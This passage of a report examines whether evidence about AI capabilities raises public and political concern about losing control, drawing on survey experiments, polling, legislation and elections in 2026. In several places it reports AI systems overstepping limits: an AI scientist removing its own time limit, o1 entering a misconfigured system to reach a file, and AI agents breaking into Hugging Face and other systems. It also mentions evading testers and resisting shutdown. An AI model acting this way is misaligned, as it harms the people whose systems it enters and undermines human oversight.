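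Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. The university's press release mentions slightly more anxiety under shorter timelines, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, people who read about 2060 were more worried about losing their jobs *within the next decade* than people who read about 2026. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the nearer date less believable. Such doubt was reasonable, since 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced teachers.

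The difference between 2060 and the other dates may also be partly luck. If none of the forecasts had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one of the three would look significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment also had only about 610 people in each group, so on a yes-or-no question it would often have missed a difference of less than 8 percentage points between two dates.

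These results cast doubt on the common advice to warn people about harms that are close to them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the failure of extinction warnings partly to people's poor grasp of exponential growth and to the lack of any link to their own lives, and cites evidence that concern rises when the harm is close, such as losing a job. Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about jobs, but bringing them closer in time had no reliable effect. People may feel that a danger is close only when they can picture it happening to them.

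In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading an ordinary scenario, writing the stories made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy views was 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites from hackers but only 0.16 for science funding, where the stories did not clearly have more effect than writing about something unrelated. Neither topic was AI risk, and the stories were fiction, not information about what AI can do. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that making a risk feel closer will change what people want done about it.

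*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews several experiments on earlier kinds of automation, which had similar results. In studies published in 2022, Zhang told people about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own jobs. This changed their factual beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences. Gallego and colleagues found that information about technological risks didn't increase support for compensating workers, but did increase support for slowing technological change. For people who fear losing control of AI, slowing it is closer to what they want than better unemployment benefits are. Researchers who ask only about welfare could therefore miss the effect that matters most here.

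*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI* describes an experiment that corrects each person's belief about the risk that automation poses to their job, then measures their economic anxiety and support for policies. This design is closer to the one needed to test the argument. A similar experiment about loss of control would correct beliefs about what AI can do.

### Warnings about catastrophe

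The Zurich political scientists mentioned at the start of the report ran the largest experiments on extinction warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms like biased decisions. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

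The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by one point and nobody else moving. On a ten-point scale, which Hoes and Gilardi also used in June, the effect was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale, and it was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 effects were zero, we would expect three or four to pass an unadjusted test by chance.

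Reading headlines about extinction didn't reliably make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In the second study, those who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third and largest study found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. So campaigners can probably raise concern about loss of control without lowering concern about discrimination.

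"Capability" in this study has little to do with what AI can do now. In the first study, participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they later asked about those separately. A person could give a higher rating after reading the headlines without learning anything about an existing system. The experiments therefore show that warnings have some effect on beliefs about catastrophe, but they don't test the first two steps of the argument.

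How someone describes AI may matter as well as what they claim about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people read briefing packets about the risks of AI. The packets differed in the technology they covered and in whether they described it as if it were a person. A study like this can help someone write a warning, but it holds the facts fairly constant, and testing the argument requires varying them while keeping the language similar.

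The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran simpler studies early on. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans and had each group of 50 read or watch one news item about the dangers of AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, average concern rose by 1.5 points after an item from *The Economist* or CNN, 1.3 after CNBC or either of two *Time* articles, and 0.7 to 0.9 after Fox News. These are large changes for a single article or video. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction also rose, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the biggest increase after the *Time* article that called for shutting down AI development.

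The Observatory noticed that items from trusted outlets tended to have larger effects. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with an average of about 58% for Fox News. But the outlets also carried different stories, and one of the two Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI rather than the dangers themselves. The Observatory would have needed to show the same story under different logos to learn whether trust made the difference. It also had no control group that read about something else, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing the study's purpose.

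Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people on Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The share who name AI rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share reached 34% in a later survey, taken after the incidents of summer 2026. These results have become more useful with time because few other pollsters asked the same question about AI risk both before and after that summer.

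If both of the last two surveys had 300 participants, the 10-point rise between them has a margin of error of about 7 points, so some of the rise is probably real. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and news about the summer's incidents caused it. This fits the argument better than most opinion poll evidence does. But company leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same months, the participants weren't a random sample of the public, and someone can put AI third on a list of disasters without worrying about it. The Observatory doesn't think the 34% means very much.

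### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event, including 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched.

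For the main question, participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range because a few people in the middle crossed from one range to the next.

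The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the risk:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they had the most to learn. The figures for experts come from two people who lowered their estimates, so we can conclude very little from them. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the talk, so someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might have given a lower rating than they would have before it.

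Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tend to move upward than if they are equally likely to move either way. This follows from the 29 people who moved up and the 6 who moved down:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The upward movement was therefore almost certainly not random. But without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't tell whether the cause was a good argument, the awkwardness of disagreeing in a room full of worried people, or unconvinced people leaving before the second survey. Anonymous voting should have reduced the social pressure, but forty people answered the first survey and not the second. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

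The audience was unusually concerned about AI. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, agreement rose to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The event shows that an argument about future AI can raise concern among people who came to hear it, but not how other people would react to learning how well AI agents write software.

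### Using a chatbot

The experiment that comes closest to testing step 3 found the opposite of what the argument predicts. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age adults in Britain to improve a badly written, rude email about a dispute at work, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards everyone answered questions about AI.

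| Statement | Agreed in control group | Change among those encouraged to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |

The last result has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people *more* negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs, but fear of job loss hardly changed. Support for government training programs rose, and the researchers suggest this was because people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might not.

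It was unclear from surveys whether using AI reduces worry, but this experiment shows that it can, at least for a few minutes afterwards. A friendly introduction to chatbots therefore seems unlikely to make people more afraid of future AI systems.

But it doesn't refute step 3, because Haslberger and colleagues didn't measure how capable people thought AI was before and after. Most people who used ChatGPT found it useful, so they may have come to think more highly of its abilities and still worried less, which would count against the argument. Or they may have imagined something menacing and worried less because AI was weaker than they had feared. In that case, they had overestimated AI, and correcting that lowered their concern, as the argument implies.

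The tasks had little to do with loss of control either. ChatGPT couldn't break into a company's network in 2023, and the tasks didn't test whether it could. Participants saw that AI could help them with office work, which is the kind of current capability most likely to make people like it. The participants also weren't typical of the public. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, about two thirds were men and about four fifths had degrees, though only 30% used ChatGPT every week and 23% said they never used it. Weighting the answers to correct for the sample's makeup left the results much the same.

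*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) reports that the researchers expect their results could change, because people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The same experiment might well come out differently with a 2026 agent that does a week's programming during the participant's lunch break. A newer project by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, compares how much weight people give to expert forecasts and to their own encounters with AI. The project is about social policy, but the same comparison would also be valuable for studying concern about loss of control.

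### Why information may not change attitudes

The simplest reason is that people don't believe the forecast. Menon and Zhang's participants had never heard of the experts and had no way to check their forecast, and a prediction of enormous change within two years needs a lot of evidence. Test results and demonstrations are easier to believe because people can see for themselves that the system did the job, though they can still suspect that the company picked a rare success from many attempts.

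People may also accept a fact without changing how concerned they are. Zhang's earlier studies are the clearest example, since they changed beliefs about automation but not policy views. Someone who opposes a universal basic income on principle has little reason to support it if they come to expect job losses in 2030 instead of 2060. Someone who learns that AI agents can find weaknesses in computer systems might conclude only that their bank needs better security.

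Effects can also fade before legislators notice them. The main experiments described here all measured opinions soon after people received the information, so they don't show how long the effects last. Longer studies are harder to interpret because the comparison group also follows the news. If researchers had told half the participants about AI hacking in June 2026, the other half would have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face in July. By August, the two groups might have had similar opinions even if the first group remembered everything it had learned.

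Other problems make information look *more* effective than it is. People who have just read five alarming headlines can usually guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and some will give that answer. Earlier answers can also influence later ones. In the ChatGPT experiment, users placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale. Haslberger and colleagues doubt that three short work tasks fundamentally changed anyone's ideology. They suggest that people who had just supported left-wing policies felt they should describe themselves as more left-wing. But the wish to seem consistent can also hide a real change if people remember their answers from before the experiment and repeat them.

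### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would begin by asking participants to read descriptions of perhaps 12 tasks and estimate how many times out of 100 the best AI system would succeed at each. An independent evaluator such as METR would supply the actual success rates. The tasks should include some that matter for loss of control and where people tend to underestimate AI, such as breaking into a computer network or completing a long software job unaided. They should also include some where people tend to overestimate AI, such as answering factual questions without making anything up.

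The researchers would then assign people at random to one of three groups. One group would learn the true results for tasks that people underestimate, and another would learn them for tasks that people overestimate. The third would get a similar lesson about something unrelated, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts. Everything the participants read would be true. Correcting beliefs in both directions is important, because different theories predict different patterns:

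| What the group learns | If higher capability raises concern | If any news about AI raises concern | If higher capability reassures people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is better than they thought | Concern rises | Concern rises | Concern falls |
| AI is worse than they thought | Concern falls | Concern rises | Concern rises |
| Nothing about AI | No change | No change | No change |

An experiment that only told people AI was better than they thought couldn't distinguish the first theory from the second. A researcher with more money could add a fourth group that watched a demonstration of the same abilities, to test whether a demonstration persuades people more than a number does.

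Concern, priority and action need separate measures. For concern, people would rate how worried they are about losing control of AI, and separately about jobs and misuse. For priority, they would have to rank AI against issues such as health care and grocery prices. For action, they could keep their full payment or give part of it to a group that wants stricter rules for AI or to one that wants looser rules. Offering both groups makes it harder to guess which choice would please the researchers, and donating costs participants money, unlike answering a survey question.

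About four weeks later, participants would get what looked like an unrelated survey from another organization. It would repeat the questions about tasks as well as those about concern, so that the researchers could see which step had failed. If people's estimates had gone back to where they started, the information didn't last. If their estimates had stayed up but their concern hadn't moved, step 3 would be wrong for those people and those tasks. The effect of belief on concern is

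(difference in concern between groups) / (difference in belief between groups)

For example, suppose that the correction raises people's estimates of AI's success by 20 points relative to the comparison group, and the share who are concerned by 2 points. Each one-point increase in the estimates then raises the share who are concerned by 0.1 points. This assumes that the correction affects concern only by changing beliefs about capability. The group that learns AI is worse than it thought provides a partial check on this assumption.

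The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who are concerned. If p is about one half, this comes to 3.92/d². A change of 5 points (d = 0.05) therefore requires 1,568 people in each group, or 4,704 in all three. If a fifth of them don't return for the second survey, the researchers must recruit 5,880.

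| Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 251 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 2.5 points | 6,272 |
| 1.25 points | 25,088 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so a 5-point effect that had half faded after four weeks would need the sample size in the third row. The other rows use the invented rates from the report's first worked example, where the share of concerned people rose by 1.25 points overall but by 12.5 points among underestimators. If researchers first identified the people who underestimated AI, they would need only 251 of them per group, or about 630 people before screening. If they gave everyone the same lesson and measured the average change, they would need 25,000 per group, and would probably conclude that information does nothing.

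Researchers could save money by also measuring concern before the lesson. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 5-point change takes about half as many participants, or 800 per group. But participants may notice the repeated question and try to please the researchers or look consistent. Asking it the first time a week before the lesson, among many questions on other subjects, would reduce this problem.

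All of this is feasible, given that Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three studies. Even finding no effect would be informative. With 1,568 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 3.5 points, so an observed difference of zero would make a true effect of 5 points unlikely.

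## Whether present capabilities persuade decision makers

The last step of the argument requires public concern to change what decision makers do. Critics reply that people in power can see exactly what AI does today and still carry on as before. They may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Today's systems look like tools. To see a future danger in them, a person needs a theory or an extrapolation, and a display of ability supplies neither.
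2. People soon treat each new ability as normal.
3. Decision makers may accept the facts and still put competition, economic growth or China first.
4. Impressive abilities may attract investment and military interest instead of caution.

Better explanations of AI could help a senator who sees it only as a clever tool. They would not sway a senator who already understands AI and wants to develop it before China does, and they might make an investor more eager to invest.

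### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of US counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
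| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall impact by 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is well outside the margin of error of about 6 points, so officials can evidently change their minds quickly. But ChatGPT arrived along with months of news coverage, and the second survey overlapped with the CAIS statement on extinction. Pew's polls showed that the public was growing more worried too, so officials may have reacted to ChatGPT, to the news or to their voters.

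Most of the respondents' worries were about what AI could do as a tool. Across both surveys, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation, and 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial. Only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% felt inadequately informed.

Teaching officials about AI may not bring the two parties much closer on policy. The Democrats and Republicans surveyed expected much the same effects from AI, but Democrats were consistently more in favor of regulation. Most of these officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to make any AI decisions in the next few years, so their answers are a weak guide to how a senator would weigh a costly restriction in 2026.

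### Seeing a tool and inferring a danger

An ability should make a leader more worried only if a dangerous future explains it better than a harmless one does. Suppose a senator gives a 10% chance that later AI systems will escape human control and a 90% chance that they will stay tools, which is odds of 1 to 9. When she learns something new about AI, she should multiply those odds by

(chance of the event if AI will escape control) / (chance of the event if AI will stay a tool)

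A model that writes superb software may be equally likely whether or not the future is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a decision maker who puts the chance of danger at 10% should stay there however good the software is. An agent that hides its actions from its testers might be three times as likely if the future is dangerous, which would move her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the critics are mostly right about displays of skill. Such displays would still persuade a senator whose only doubt was that AI would ever be so capable, which is the case the four-step argument describes.

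Even alarming behavior often has an ordinary explanation, which brings the ratio back towards 1. Scott Alexander's essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024) describes an "AI scientist", built by the Japanese startup Sakana, that ran experiments on computer programs and wrote papers about them. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case, pointed out that its coding tool worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit.

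The other example is Strawberry, the nickname of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI asked it to hack into a protected file, but had accidentally made the file inaccessible. The model got into a misconfigured part of the computer that it shouldn't have been able to reach, and used it to get the file. OpenAI called this benign and the sort of troubleshooting it expects from models, but also said it reflected key elements of power seeking. Because OpenAI itself described the event both ways, a legislator who hears about it secondhand will probably choose the description that fits what she already thinks.

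Some legislators have nevertheless inferred future risks from present capabilities. In June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September to ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. Their criteria for superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring, include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

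Existing systems have done some version of the first two. So the sponsors partly defined a future danger by things AI does now, which the critics say doesn't happen. Still, sponsoring a bill requires little of a legislator, and neither bill has become law.

### How new abilities become normal

People have often said they would believe a machine was intelligent once it could do a particular task, then changed their minds when a machine did it. Alexander's examples are conversation, chess, resolving ambiguous pronouns, poetry and mathematical proofs. He offers three explanations and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence without having it may be easier than anyone expected. People may be too proud to credit a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may always look like search and statistics to someone who can see how it works.

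Alexander thinks the same thing is happening with signs of danger. In 2010, people would have said that a dangerous AI would lie to users, do things its makers never wanted, edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done a weak version of each. Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape from their computers and leaves the problem to the cybersecurity staff. He fears that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

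Alexander doesn't think people were wrong to dismiss any of these cases. The problem is hard because someone who correctly dismisses ten weak examples gets into the habit, and may then dismiss a strong one.

The summer of 2026 was a much harder test of Alexander's prediction, because the agents' break-ins had victims outside the laboratory. Congress did react, and in mid-September *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still treated rogue cyberattacks as a main reason for concern about AI. Taken literally, Alexander's prediction was wrong.

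A milder version of Alexander's prediction has held up better. One of the new bills would have a standards agency write rules for the secure use of AI agents, and another would make developers liable for hacking by their agents. Both treat rogue AI much as Alexander expected, as a job for cybersecurity staff and lawyers. That may not be a bad thing, because a liability rule can make a company careful even if nobody there is frightened, provided the danger grows slowly enough for lawsuits to keep up.

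Legislators could also set a threshold before they get used to the capabilities of systems above it. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the new department had its safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Such a threshold applies even if people no longer find the newest model alarming, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do.

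Forum users had argued about frightening events since 2023, when the post about AI scares predicted that such events would shift opinion. One commenter said the world needed a fire alarm, as it had with nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that people had feared the bomb since 1945, but nobody restricted the arms race until the Cuban Missile Crisis scared the high commands on both sides. (The crisis was in October 1962 and the first test ban treaty in August 1963, each about a year later than the commenter thought.) This example supports the critics more than the commenter may have intended, because leaders had known what the bomb could do for 17 years before a near-disaster made them act.

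The post's author expected the next scares to come from AI agents, but later admitted that agents had worked much less well than expected. The author also worried that if the public feared AI and most people in the field did not, governments would side with the experts and adopt rules that sounded like supervision but did little. By autumn 2026, some of the most prominent people in the field were asking for restrictions, which largely removed that reason for weak rules.

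### Competition, growth and China

President Trump is the clearest case of someone who thinks highly of AI's abilities without becoming cautious. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in their documents (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026)). In early November he said he was "100 percent in favor" of it and that it would make states rich, as quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The slogan doesn't prove what he believes, but a briefing on how capable AI is would be unlikely to surprise him.

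Trump opposes a slowdown in AI development because China might gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and AP adds that he sees AI as driving the stock market. Neither stated reason is about what AI can currently do. In the poll the Times reported, slightly under half of adults called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

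Competition can also restrain people who are worried. Suppose the head of an AI company and a rival can each slow down or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the head of the company, where c is how much he dreads the danger his own racing creates. The numbers are again invented.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Whatever the rival does, he races if c is below 1 and slows down if it is above 2. If c is between 1 and 2, he will slow down if the rival does, but he won't go first. If the rival's racing would cause much of the same danger anyway, c is smaller in the right-hand column, so slowing down alone makes even less sense.

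Many people at AI companies seem to be in that middle range. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signers know frontier systems well and worry about them, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible, rather than asking their employers to stop, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This suggests that concern is more likely to make an agreement possible than to make anyone stop first.

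### Investment and military interest

AI capability attracts money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market launch in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Investors had plenty of time to hear this warning, and some may even have taken it as a sales pitch, since it implied that the company's product was powerful.

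Whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on what the companies do with their position. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. When recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, the rivals take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but thinks that Anthropic also pushes the others to race by trying to stay ahead. Both effects are plausible, and the second could easily be larger.

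Some of the industry's money goes into politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. The total is about $390 million, though these donors surely had reasons besides AI. There was also money on the other side, from Public First, a group of super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) that has ties to Anthropic and supports stricter rules.

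There is less evidence of military interest in these months. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI, and its members include the Pentagon's technology chief. Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before its newly elected members take office. That would show caution about China rather than about losing control of AI.

### Why company heads disagreed

The leaders of AI companies are a useful test case, because ignorance of AI can't explain much of what they do. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported on 12 September that Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both wanted progress to slow. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet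 With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

Amodei's stated reason is capability, mainly future capability. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. His main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor without human help. He doesn't think today's systems can do this, but says they may be able to soon. So he has extrapolated from systems he knows well, as hoped for in the four-step argument.

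The delay puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, although the company is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one.

Critics see self-interest in this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can handle would let incumbents shut out everyone else. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would control the regulator. The first objection has some force, but a company that wanted only to protect its position could have lobbied for the law and still trained its model on schedule.

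Harm is a more likely cause in Altman's case, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. But Brockman also helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes Public First. OpenAI's leaders have therefore supported both sides, and it is hard to say which support will matter more.

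### The accord, the states and Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier AI. The accord is voluntary, which fits with Trump's earlier executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of new models.

Harm and public pressure probably led to the accord, and competition probably kept it weak. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to controls that keep their models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which sounds like a response to the summer's break-ins. At the signing, five weeks before an election, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence in the technology (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)), which suggests public pressure. The accord has no penalties, as one would expect from a president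 who wants to win the AI race and companies that want to stay in it.

The companies' voluntary commitments may still have some effect. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

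Some states, including Illinois and California, have gone further and passed laws, but state lawmaking on AI began well before the break-ins. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. These dealt with matters like political deepfakes, profiling and AI in policing, so existing or easily imagined harms were probably the main cause. Many states are also controlled by one party, which makes it easier to pass any law. But some state legislators were thinking further ahead. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat in Congress in November and wants federal rules against catastrophic risks.

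Congress has done much less. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. Days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, while Trump opposed regulation. By early December the parties still hadn't agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. AP attributes some of that week's urgency to hearings about whether powerful Nvidia chips could have reached China, which is a worry about a rival country rather than about what AI might do by itself.

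### Concern that works through voters

Defenders of the argument can accept much of this and reply that capability is necessary but not sufficient. AI agents couldn't have broken into systems without the ability to hack, and nobody would spend billions on data centers for a useless technology. On this view, AI's abilities influence politicians indirectly, by causing harms and costs that voters notice.

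The midterm elections of 3 November support this, at least for data centers. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Six days later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, and no measure on the control of frontier systems has moved as fast.

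Politicians had begun to respond before the vote. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said his state would be the center of AI development, but as opposition grew he promised to stop issuing permits for data centers. He still lost, to an opponent who said the pause was in name only. Some permits had in fact gone through after his promise.

It is less clear that AI decided many races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But if 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters by chance. Democrats were also winning for other reasons, and voters cared more about the economy, high prices and corruption than about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds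 that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

South Carolina may be the best single example of the limits of lobbying money once voters care about an issue. A super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost too.

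As with the wider backlash, voters didn't need to know what frontier systems can do to support local ballot measures against data centers. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes their support mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. He counts about 33 restrictive measures that passed, while Crowell & Moring count over 40. The elections therefore show that concern can move decision makers, but not that knowledge of AI produced that concern.

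Opposition to data centers may not turn into support for controls on frontier AI either. Newsweek found that the two parties in Congress had similar average views on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but were far apart on data centers. On a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. One forum commenter had predicted that Republicans would become accelerationists and Democrats would join the safety camp. So far, that prediction fits the parties' views on data centers much better than their views on safety, which should help anyone seeking a bipartisan law.

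### Systems that are plainly general and autonomous

It may also be too early to judge. The forum post in favor of clumsy AI agents argued that attitudes to current AI are little evidence of attitudes to AGI, because most people have never seriously imagined a machine with its own goals. A chatbot doesn't plan while its user is away, so people can admire its intelligence without fearing it. The author thinks many experts who dismiss the danger mainly doubt that such a machine will arrive soon, and would lose their reason for calm if one visibly did.

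The author expected opinion to change very fast once it started, as it did with COVID in early 2020, when a few alarmed people told everyone they knew. The same could happen in government. The author wasn't sure this would help, because a frightened United States might slow down and let China catch up or win, or both countries might cut corners in a closer race.

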